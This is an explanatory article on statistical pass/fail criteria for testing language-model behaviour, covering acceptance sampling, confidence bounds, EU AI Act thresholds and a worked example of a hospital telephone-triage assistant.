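# Statistical acceptance criteria for AI model behaviour in conformity testing

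## Pass/fail testing and systems whose answers vary

A statistical acceptance criterion is a rule for accepting or rejecting a product based on a sample. The rule specifies in advance how often the product may fail, how many trials to run and how many failures to allow in those trials. The product is accepted if it fails no more than the allowed number of times. For a language model, the rule could limit how often the model gives a caller the wrong advice. Such a rule is attractive because a language model can give different answers to the same request, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

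Tests of this kind are a form of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines this as a demonstration that an object fulfils stated requirements. The object can be a product, service, system or person. The requirements can be detailed or general, and can come from a regulation, standard or technical specification.

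The type of assessment depends on who is responsible for the result. A provider that assesses its own product carries out a first-party assessment, as does a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control. A buyer, or anyone else with a user's interest in the product, carries out a second-party assessment. A body with no such interest and no tie to the provider carries out a third-party assessment. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a set of guidelines for judging conformity when results are uncertain, lists the two usual end products of an assessment, a supplier's declaration and a third-party certificate.

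ISO/IEC also distinguishes testing, which determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, from inspection, which can rest on professional judgement when the requirement is general. Measuring the lead in a toy's paint is testing, while deciding whether a building site has adequate fencing is inspection.

### What a fixed check assumes

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists three steps in the simplest kind of check: measuring a property, comparing the result with the requirement and deciding what to do next. In one of its examples, a grocery scale must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g with a standard 1 kg weight on it.

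This works because several conditions hold at once. The scale has one property of interest, with what OIML calls "an essentially unique true value", and someone has set limits for that property. The specification identifies unambiguously the object and characteristic it covers, a condition that ISO's *Statistical methods* (2003), the earlier edition of the guidelines, states expressly. Putting the same weight on the scale again gives nearly the same reading. The small remaining scatter comes mostly from the measurement process, and a better procedure would reduce it.

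Most of these assumptions fail for a language model. Its output is text, so a grader (a person or another model) has to decide whether a response counts as a failure. There is often no single right response to compare it with, which software engineers call the test oracle problem. The variation in results comes from the model itself, so better measurement will not remove it. The model can also change while its name stays the same. The only assumption that still fully holds is that people can set a limit on how much failure they will accept.

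In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) argue that ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality standard for AI systems, names qualities but lacks a robust statistical method for checking correctness. They propose adding a numerical limit (for example, a fraud detector must catch at least 95% of frauds) and a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the system's true performance. They tried this on two industrial systems and showed the results to four practitioners, who found the approach suitable, but this is thin evidence that it leads to better decisions. Both systems also had unusually well-defined correct answers. A transaction either was or was not a fraud, and an expert had worked out an acceptable range for the free space in each photograph of the cargo deck of an oil platform supplied by ship. Free-form advice to a worried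 caller has no correct answer defined this clearly.

### Statistics in conformity assessment before AI

Conformity assessment already dealt with probability before it was applied to AI, although people sometimes describe it as deterministic. ISO describes statistical hypothesis testing as common practice wherever measurement or sampling brings uncertainty. OIML's guide is largely about the chance that measurement error leads to a wrong verdict. One remedy it covers is the guard band, a margin between the limit in the requirement and the stricter limit that the tester applies to the reading.

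A second tradition, acceptance sampling, deals with lots, which are batches of near-identical items. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized the method, and the US military was the first to use it, to test bullets during the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but testing none would have risked malfunctions in battle, so inspectors fired a random sample and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality. ISO warns against treating acceptance sampling and conformity assessment as the same activity, because they have different objectives and handle risk differently.

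The two traditions still have much in common, and some ordinary requirements closely resemble those an AI system would need. ISO's examples include a shipment of crude oil with no more than 2% sulphur by mass and a shipment of apples with less than 0.2% by mass infected with pests. The apples are the closer parallel because the requirement allows a small share of bad ones.

The parallel fails in two ways. An inspector can draw at random from a finite shipment of apples, but a language model's future answers do not exist yet, so the tester has to construct a stand-in for them. Whether an answer is bad may also depend on who asked and why, while an infected apple is infected whoever picks it up.

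### A constructed example: the triage assistant

In this hypothetical example, a hospital wants a language model to take calls on its public telephone line. Software transcribes what the caller says, and the model replies and chooses what happens next. It can transfer the call to the emergency line, book an appointment, direct the caller to other help or fetch a nurse. The hospital writes the instructions, a vendor supplies the model, and an outside body will test the assistant before it takes real calls.

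The hospital states two requirements.

- Requirement A: the assistant sends every caller who describes chest pain to the emergency line.
- Requirement B: when a caller is distressed, the assistant decides whether that caller needs a booking, other help or a nurse.

Requirement A is like a rule, and two graders reading the same transcript will mostly agree on whether the caller described chest pain and where the call went. Requirement B involves discretionary behaviour, where no complete rule fixes the right response and the model has to weigh the circumstances. In ISO/IEC's terms, Requirement A suits testing, while Requirement B is closer to what an inspector would settle by professional judgement.

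*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated telephone triage, reports that a panel of five expert nurses reached the reference decision in 94.4% of cases on 50 written scenarios, with decisions ranging from calling an ambulance to care at home. The panel would therefore have failed a test that required perfect agreement on every scenario. The figure covers the whole range of complaints, and nurses may well do better on chest pain alone.

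### Three sources of variation

Suppose that on Monday the assistant sends a test caller with chest pain to the emergency line, and on Friday it offers another caller with chest pain an appointment. The cause could be chance, a difference between the two calls or a change in the assistant. A tester needs to distinguish these causes because they require different remedies.

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, and the software normally picks each piece at random from a set of weighted candidates. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 patient descriptions, ten times each, and asked them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some runs and wrong on others in 20 of the 45 cases. Another, gpt-4.5-preview, was in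 every case either right on all ten runs or wrong on all ten. The amount of variation evidently differs between models, so a tester cannot assume that the variation measured in one model will hold for another.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature zero. The completions varied because of how the server groups requests for processing. Software can enforce identical results, but it reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third. A more basic objection is that a test at zero examines a different system if the hospital will run its assistant at an ordinary temperature. In a true/false example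 that *GYROval* takes from Miller, lowering the temperature from one to zero raised the expected score from two thirds to three quarters.

Differences between contexts would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same words. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the scatter among answers to one question "prediction noise" and the scatter from the choice of questions "data noise". If a model never changes its answers and can handle half of all possible true/false questions, its score on exams of 100 randomly chosen questions will still typically vary by about five points either way. Repeating the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

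In triage, most wrong answers can come from scenarios that the system gets wrong every time. Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 scenarios, without a clinical guideline, and had it assign one of five levels of urgency. The answer changed between runs in 20% of the scenarios. In 12 scenarios it was wrong all ten times, and those 12 account for about 70% of all the wrong answers. A tester who left them out would have measured a much lower error rate, and repeating the test on the remaining scenarios would not have revealed the problem. The scenarios were synthetic and the model ran at low reasoning effort, so the error rates may not apply to other assistants.

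Small changes in the situation can affect a system's answer as much as the medical complaint itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinical vignettes, each under 16 conditions. When family or friends in the vignette played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. The tool handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly but under-triaged 52% of emergencies overall. According to DHInsights, OpenAI replied that the tool is for conversations with follow-up questions, not single prompts. The dispute is about which mix of uses the test should represent, so more trials of the same kind cannot settle it.

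A system can change after it passes a test, because vendors replace models and hospitals rewrite instructions. Across the 22 models that Kopka and colleagues compared, accuracy ranged from 44% to 74%, with no overall improvement in newer releases. Every model except gpt-5 recognised both emergency cases on all ten runs, while gpt-5 missed two of 20 attempts in one setting and three of 20 in another. Two cases are too few to prove a decline, but the results show why a pass for one version is poor evidence that its successor would pass.

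A model can also change without notice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three public chatbots 150 respiratory questions in two rounds, several days apart. The clinical content of the answers was consistent between rounds for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The researchers could see the model name on the screen but not the underlying version or settings, so they did not attribute the differences between rounds to chance alone.

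*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes sources of measurement error that more trials can reduce from those they cannot. Averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repetitions reduces the error from variation among them. The effect of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method does not shrink, however many trials the tester runs under that choice.

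### Failure rate, confidence and the two wrong verdicts

Under the statistical approach, the tester measures how often the assistant fails rather than whether it passes one check. The failure rate is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated mixture of uses ends in failure. For requirement A, a trial could be one call in which the caller describes chest pain, and a failure would be any such call that does not go to the emergency line. Although individual answers vary, the failure rate has a single true value to measure, as in the grocery scale example, provided that the tester fixes the mixture of calls and the frozen configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompts, tools and settings.

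Testers can't observe the failure rate directly, so they infer it from the failures in a sample of calls. A small sample can easily miss failures. An assistant that mishandles one chest-pain call in 20 has about a 60% chance of passing ten independent test calls without a failure. With 100 calls, that chance falls below 1%.

The tester uses the sample to compute an upper confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the failure rate. The confidence level describes how reliable this method is. At a 95% confidence level, if the whole test were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular assistant is safe.

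The evidence may also be too weak to support either a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, passes an agent if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the required rate, fails it if the whole interval lies below that rate, and otherwise returns an inconclusive result. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With the same 90% success rate over 200 trials, the interval narrows to 85.3% to 93.5%, and the agent passes. ISO's guidelines for physical products likewise provide for inconclusive results.

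Two kinds of wrong verdict remain possible. False acceptance means passing a system whose failure rate is above the tolerated one, and its probability is known in quality control as the consumer's risk. False rejection means failing a system that is good enough, and its probability is the producer's risk. If the outside body passes the assistant only when the 95% upper bound is at or below the tolerated failure rate, it limits the chance of false acceptance to 5%. However, an assistant only slightly better than the limit will then usually fail. ISO explicitly accepts this drawback, and notes that a two-stage test, with a second round of measurement where the first leaves doubt, can reduce it.

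If the hospital wrongly accepts an assistant, too many callers with heart attacks may be given an appointment for the following week. If it wrongly rejects a sound one, callers wait longer for a nurse. The hospital can use statistics to calculate the risk of each error for a given sample, but not to decide what failure rate to tolerate. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds defined beforehand, but it gives no general figure.

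## The tolerated failure rate and who sets it

A test might show that the triage assistant misdirects 0.8% of callers with chest pain, but it cannot show whether 0.8% is low enough. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, what help callers would get without the assistant and how much risk the hospital may fairly impose on them. Someone has to make a value judgement to set the tolerated failure rate, and two doctors who agree on the measurement could still disagree about whether to open the line.

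Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare choosing a tolerated failure rate to setting a speed limit. Driving within the limit still leads to some accidents, which society accepts in return for mobility. Engineers can estimate how many more people will die if the limit rises, but they cannot determine from that estimate how many deaths faster travel is worth.

Facts still matter when choosing the tolerated failure rate. A hospital that finds its nurses misdirect 4% of callers with chest pain has a reason to accept a failure rate from an AI model that it would otherwise have rejected. The state of the technology matters too, because a limit that was ambitious two years ago may be lax once most systems can beat it.

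Whoever sets the limit has to do so before the test. If a tester measures a failure rate of 2.1% and the hospital then settles on a limit of 2.5%, the assistant could not have failed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical analysis of this requirement, explains that accuracy here means how well the system does the job its provider designed it for, given the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and not only the share of correct answers.

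Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against thresholds defined beforehand. These include probabilistic thresholds, such as a tolerated failure rate, which must suit the system's intended purpose.

The Act gives no figure, so the provider has to set one. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of common gaps in compliance with the Act, counts it as a gap if a provider measures performance but sets no absolute limit, and it does not accept "better than baseline" as a limit. Under this interpretation, which is not a court's, the hospital could not simply promise that the assistant will do better than its nurses. It would have to measure the nurses' performance and write down a figure.

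The Act also requires the provider to document its choices. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the technical documentation must list the metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

In most cases the provider then assesses its own system. Some systems need a third-party assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. This applies, for example, to AI in medical devices that already need such an assessment under EU product law. After a system reaches the market, national authorities monitor it and can impose fines of up to €15 million.

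The hospital could be the provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the vendor in the example supplies only the model. The assistant would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A hospital that opened its line today would have no legal duty under Articles 9 and 15 to set a tolerated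 failure rate.

### Standards that give a procedure but no number

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use these standards. But according to the European Commission, if a product meets one listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A failure rate in a harmonised standard would therefore matter a great deal.

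So far there is no tolerated failure rate under the EU AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 the Official Journal listed only one harmonised standard for the Act. That standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how AI providers define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Because the standard concerns how a provider runs its organisation, a provider could follow it carefully and still choose a lax limit on failures.

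CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version of draft standard prEN 18228 issued for comment in May, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the same clause states that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A hospital that tolerated a 5% failure rate and one that tolerated 0.5% could therefore both follow the required procedure, provided that each could justify its criteria.

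Accuracy will have its own standard, now numbered prEN 18229-4. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, like others writing earlier, expected accuracy and robustness to appear in prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 that part covered transparency, as Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for prEN 18229-4, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

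It is too early to know whether Part 4 will include any numbers, but a failure rate for telephone triage would be out of place in it. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the planned standard and describes it as not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect harmonised standards to focus on procedure. They argue that standards bodies generally avoid hard value questions and that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

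### Choices that shape the number

A tolerated failure rate means little until someone decides what to count. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system appears accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the acceptance threshold. Their main example is software that detects melanoma from photographs of moles.

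The choice of metric can make a useless system look excellent. One melanoma app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that never reported it could score about as well across the whole population. Similarly, if 2% of the hospital's callers have chest pain, an assistant that never used the emergency line would still handle the other 98% without breaking requirement A. The failure rate for requirement A therefore counts only chest-pain calls.

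An assistant that sent every caller to the emergency line would never fail that metric, so the hospital also has to limit needless transfers and decide how to balance the two kinds of error. If it combined them in a single score, a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other, and an outsider would struggle to work out the weight given to each. Separate limits are easier to inspect, but someone still has to make a value judgement about which should be stricter.

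Measurement involves similar choices. The test calls have to represent the people who will use the line. A tester who matches the sample to those callers by age and by sex separately may still include too few older women to notice a problem that affects them. The tester must also choose how to estimate the result's uncertainty.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the proper threshold depends on the system's role. If melanoma software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, they would require it to perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. A tool that decides which patients a specialist should see first might be acceptable even if it is less accurate than the existing procedure, because it helps the specialist spend time on the patients who need it most. One reason to demand more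 of software than of people is that patients may find its decisions harder to contest.

How the threshold applies can matter as much as its value. It could apply to callers as a whole or to each group separately, and to the measured failure rate or the upper end of its confidence interval. If a hospital announced a limit of 1% without settling these points, the tester could choose either a strict test or a lenient one.

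### Two proposals for fixing the limit

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage scheme. In the first stage, a public authority, rather than the developer or the tester, sets the acceptable failure probability and the domain, meaning the range of inputs over which the system must behave reliably. In the second stage, a statistical test computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is at or below the authority's limit.

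The main advantage is that everyone can see that the authority is responsible for the limit and the tester for the measurement. The developer cannot redefine success after a disappointing test. Because the limit and the domain are public, others can repeat the test and confirm or overturn the result.

The scheme does not explain how the authority should choose the tolerated failure rate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is a matter of governance, not engineering, and that a certificate is only as meaningful as the limit it is based on. In their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, they borrow a limit from aviation without arguing that it suits cars. The authority can also define the domain wrongly. If it left out callers with poor phone lines, the assistant could pass and still fail those callers regularly.

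Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, leave the number with the provider but make it declare how it got there. Their software checks AI systems automatically before release. For robustness, which they measure as the share of test attacks that a system withstands, they calculate the required pass rate as follows:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop from that rate that the provider has declared tolerable. The floor, τ_floor, comes from a source outside the provider, such as a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The software records all three values with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them.

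The same formula could apply to requirement A. It gives a pass rate, so the tolerated failure rate is one minus the result. Suppose the provider claims that the assistant handles 99% of chest-pain calls correctly, allows a drop of half a percentage point and must meet a floor of 98%. The required pass rate is then 98.5%, and the tolerated failure rate is 1.5%. If the provider had claimed 97%, the floor would apply and the tolerated failure rate would be 2%.

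This gives providers an incentive to make deliberately modest claims. A provider that claims 99.8% has to keep its failure rate at or below 0.7%, while one that makes a modest claim may fail almost three times as often. Only the floor protects against this, so whoever sets the floor again makes most of the value judgement.

Paul and Nandy also compare the limit with the measured pass rate, without a confidence bound. With 200 test calls and a tolerated failure rate of 1.5%, an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass about one time in four.

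They tried their software on two commercial systems, and it found the same problems as a manual audit by experts. One was a financial advice chatbot that gave prohibited advice in response to 8% of 200 test attacks. They report that this broke the declared limit, but they do not state the limit in the case study. They acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

### Ways to derive a number

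Aviation derives its failure limits from the harm that society will accept. Engineers classify each aircraft function by how serious its failure would be, and a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The same method works with any limit. A later section discusses whether anyone could test a language model to the level required for flight control.

Levy and Perl divide the tolerated failure rate among the conditions a system will face. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs, and the sum must stay within the overall limit. Suppose the hospital tolerates a 1% failure rate and 10% of chest-pain calls come over a noisy line. If the assistant fails on 0.5% of clear calls, it can fail on up to 5.5% of noisy ones (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%).

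In this example, callers on noisy lines would face eleven times the risk of everyone else, and the total would not show it. If most of those callers had old phones or were calling from a busy street, the hospital would have to decide whether that was fair. It could set a separate maximum for each condition, but that would require a larger test.

The hospital could also compare the assistant with the nurses who do the job now. This standard is easy to explain to the public, and it stops the hospital from rejecting an assistant that would be an improvement. However, nurses differ, so the hospital has to choose whether to use the average nurse or the best one as the benchmark. It also needs nurses' error rates for the same task. For example, the error rate of the nurses' panel in the study by Janiszewski and colleagues would not be a suitable benchmark for telephone calls about chest pain.

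The existing service as a whole is often a better comparison than its nurses alone. If one caller in ten hangs up before a nurse answers, those callers get no help, however good the nurses are. But a badly understaffed line sets a low standard, and a hospital that used it as the comparison could accept a worse model because of its own neglect.

The hospital could also weigh how bad the different errors are. Suppose it decides that misdirecting one caller with chest pain is 1,000 times as bad as giving one caller a long wait, and that the assistant would spare every caller a long wait. If one call in 50 concerns chest pain, the assistant prevents 50 long waits for every chest-pain call. The hospital could then accept a failure rate on chest-pain calls up to 5 percentage points (50 in 1,000) above the present rate.

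Few people would want to defend that result to the family of a caller who died. One could reply that the ratio should have been 100,000 to one, which would reduce the extra allowance to 0.05 points. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing about melanoma, raise the deeper objection that any such ratio assumes we can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The calculation is still a useful check, because the hospital has to state what it is trading and can see how strongly the answer depends on a ratio that nobody can measure.

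### Public limits or the provider's own

The strongest reason for a public limit is that the people who bear the risk are not the ones who profit from a lenient test. Most providers assess their own systems, and one that also sets its own limit can nearly always pass. A public limit lets patients know what risk they face and object to it. It also allows fair comparison between products, which is hard when their certificates are based on different private limits.

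The main argument for letting providers set the limit is that the high-risk uses in the Act vary widely, from education to law enforcement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all of them. The provider also knows the intended purpose best and can tighten its limit quickly when the technology improves, while a law or a standard may take years to change. If the limit is set publicly, providers may treat it as a target and stop improving once they reach it.

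These arguments are strong against a single number for all AI systems, but much weaker against a limit for one narrow and common task. A health authority could set a maximum failure rate for chest-pain calls without having to assess software that marks exams, and hospitals could still choose a stricter limit. For unusual uses, where no authority has the necessary knowledge, a declared limit with published reasons is probably the best available option.

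Moving the decision to a standards body would not automatically make it public. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the European standards, and they join through their national standards bodies. Commission staff attend some meetings but do not write the text. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

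### A number for requirement A

Requirement A covers every caller who describes chest pain, so, read literally, it tolerates no failures. No finite number of test calls can show that a failure rate is zero. The hospital can keep "every caller" as its aim and investigate each failure, but it needs a tolerated failure rate above zero for the test.

All the inputs below are assumptions made for the example:

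- The line receives 100,000 calls a year, and in 2,000 of them the caller describes chest pain.
- One in ten of those 2,000 callers has a dangerous condition such as a heart attack.
- An audit of recorded calls shows that nurses currently fail to send 3% of callers with chest pain to the emergency line.
- The hospital's board decides, after consulting patients, that the assistant may misdirect no more than two callers with a dangerous condition a year.

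About 200 callers a year have both chest pain and a dangerous condition. Tolerating two misdirected callers out of 200 gives a failure rate of 1%. A limit based on the nurses' record would have been 3%, or about six such callers a year, so the hospital adopts the stricter figure. Requirement A then becomes testable: of all calls in which the caller describes chest pain, the assistant may fail to send the caller to the emergency line in at most 1%.

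The limit depends heavily on the inputs. It would fall to 0.5% if one in five callers with chest pain had a dangerous condition, or if the number of calls doubled, because the board set its maximum as a number of people, not a percentage. If the board had accepted four misdirected callers instead of two, the limit would be 2%. The hospital can check the number of calls and the share of dangerous conditions against its records, but it can't use them to determine how many people it is acceptable to put at risk.

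The hospital also needs a limit on needless transfers. If the emergency line can take ten extra calls a day, or 3,650 a year, and almost none of the other 98,000 callers need it, the assistant can transfer at most about 3.7% of them. This limit depends on staffing, so the hospital could raise it by hiring more people.

The 1% figure also depends on the assistant being equally likely to fail callers with dangerous and harmless conditions. Suppose it misdirects 2.8% of the callers in real danger, perhaps because they are too breathless to explain themselves, and 0.8% of the rest. The overall failure rate is still 1%, but the assistant misdirects between five and six people in danger each year, almost three times as many as the board agreed to. To keep its promise, the hospital would have to apply the 1% limit to those callers separately.

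## Sample size, acceptance number and confidence bound

The hospital has a tolerated failure rate of 1% for requirement A, but the outside body still needs a sampling plan, which sets how many test calls to run and how many failures to allow. It can calculate both once the hospital has decided the largest chance of false acceptance it will tolerate. The first example uses a tolerated failure rate of 5% because the arithmetic is easier to follow with a looser limit.

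### From a count of failures to a verdict

The null hypothesis is that the assistant is not good enough, meaning that its true failure rate, p, is at or above the tolerated rate, p₀. The assistant passes only if its results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis, so the provider bears the burden of proof.

Suppose the tester runs n calls, drawing each one afresh from the mixture of uses, and counts the failures. Some calls will be harder than others, but this does not matter as long as the tester draws every call independently. Each trial then has the same chance p of ending in failure, and the number of failures, X, follows the binomial distribution:

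P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Ten rewordings of one call would not count as ten independent trials, a problem that the next section takes up.

Summing the formula over k from 0 to x gives the probability of x or fewer failures. The tester calculates this probability for a system exactly at the limit, where p = p₀. A worse system would be even less likely to produce so few failures. If the probability is no greater than a chosen error level, α, the assistant passes.

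The tester can also reach the verdict through an upper confidence bound. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, finds the failure rate u at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

P(X ≤ x, if p = u) = α

This u is the upper bound at confidence level 1 − α. If every trial fails, the bound is 100%. Otherwise, software can compute it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. As *RubricWorld* (2026) points out, the beta distribution is used here only for computation. It does not bring in any prior belief about the system.

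The acceptance number and the confidence bound always give the same verdict. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the upper bound is at or below p₀ exactly when the chance of x or fewer failures at p₀ is at or below α. The tester can therefore calculate the acceptance number before the test, as the largest x that meets this condition, and afterwards only has to count failures.

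The method works for samples of any size without approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for the matching lower bound on a success rate. The proof also shows that the method is slightly stricter than its stated error level α, because the number of failures is always whole and the actual error rate can therefore rarely equal α exactly.

### A plan with 400 trials

This example uses a tolerated failure rate of 5%, an error level of 2.5% and 400 trials. The error level corresponds to a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence, which is also the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval.

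A system that fails exactly 5% of the time would average 20 failures in 400 trials. The probability of it having 11 or fewer failures is 1.9%, and the probability of 12 or fewer is 3.6%. Since 3.6% is more than the permitted 2.5%, the acceptance number is 11. The confidence bounds lead to the same acceptance number, because the bound is below 5% after 11 failures (4.87%) and above 5% after 12 (5.18%).

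An assistant that fails 12 of 400 test calls therefore does not pass, although its measured failure rate is only 3%. The binomial formula also gives the chance of passing for any true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing (400 trials, at most 11 failures) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 89.0% |
| 3% | 46.0% |
| 4% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 1.9% |

A graph of these values is the plan's operating characteristic curve. It shows the risk of false acceptance at true failure rates of 5% and above, and the risk of false rejection at lower rates. This plan protects callers well, but a provider whose assistant fails 3% of the time, well within the limit, will be rejected more often than not. To be fairly sure of passing, the provider needs a true failure rate of 2% or less.

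A larger sample makes the curve steeper. With 2,000 trials and the same error level, the tester could allow 80 failures, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would pass more than 99% of the time.

The sample needed depends mostly on the gap between the true rate and the limit. Priye and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10%, an error level of 5% and a true rate of 5%, where 179 trials give an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups separately, with the 5% error level covering all of them together, raises this to 450 trials for each group. If the true rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407 trials. A hospital that wants separate limits for older women or callers on noisy lines can probably run the trials for the extra groups, but not the trials needed for an assistant that only just meets the limit.

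### Plans that allow no failures

The smallest sample for any limit comes from a plan that allows no failures at all. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For a system at the limit, this must be no more than α, so the number of trials must satisfy:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 1% and an error level of 5%, the result is 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials. A limit of 0.1% at the same error level requires 2,995 trials. Lower limits quickly become impractical to test this way, as a later section explains.

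The formula simplifies when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p, and that of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a vendor reports 100 chest-pain calls without a mistake, the hospital can conclude that the failure rate is below about 3%, but not that it is below 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7.

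Zero-failure plans need few trials and are easy to explain, but a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate sharply. After 298 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is almost exactly 1%. If the 299th trial fails, it rises to 1.58%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar abrupt changes in bounds on how often a model produces harmful output.

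Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested software that uses a small language model to read long logs of changes. Each trial was a stretch of about 43,700 events, and the software failed the trial if it misread any of them. The target was a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. The software passed all 299 trials, which put the lower confidence bound 0.003 percentage points above the target. On a fresh machine with 299 new trials, it failed one and so missed the target. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 trials, enough to allow one failure, and the software passed with exactly one.

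The failed re-run is weak evidence that anything had changed. If the true failure rate was 0.2% throughout, the software would fail a 299-trial test 45% of the time. A later section covers the separate problem of retesting after a failure.

### What allowing some failures gains

Under every plan below for requirement A, an assistant that misdirects 1% of chest-pain calls has at most a 5% chance of passing. The plans differ in how likely a better assistant is to pass.

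| Test calls | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 76% |
| 913 | 4 | 52% | 96% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% | More than 99% |

An assistant that misdirects one chest-pain call in 500 has one-fifth of the failure rate the hospital allows, yet the 299-call plan would reject it almost half the time. Tripling the sample and allowing four failures reduces that risk to about 4%.

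Ten failures in 1,693 calls are slightly better evidence of a failure rate below 1% than no failures in 200, though some people will find it shocking that a safety test allows ten callers with chest pain to go to the wrong place. The hospital should still investigate each failure, since ten similar ones may reveal a fault that it can fix. Fixing the fault changes the assistant, so the old test result no longer applies.

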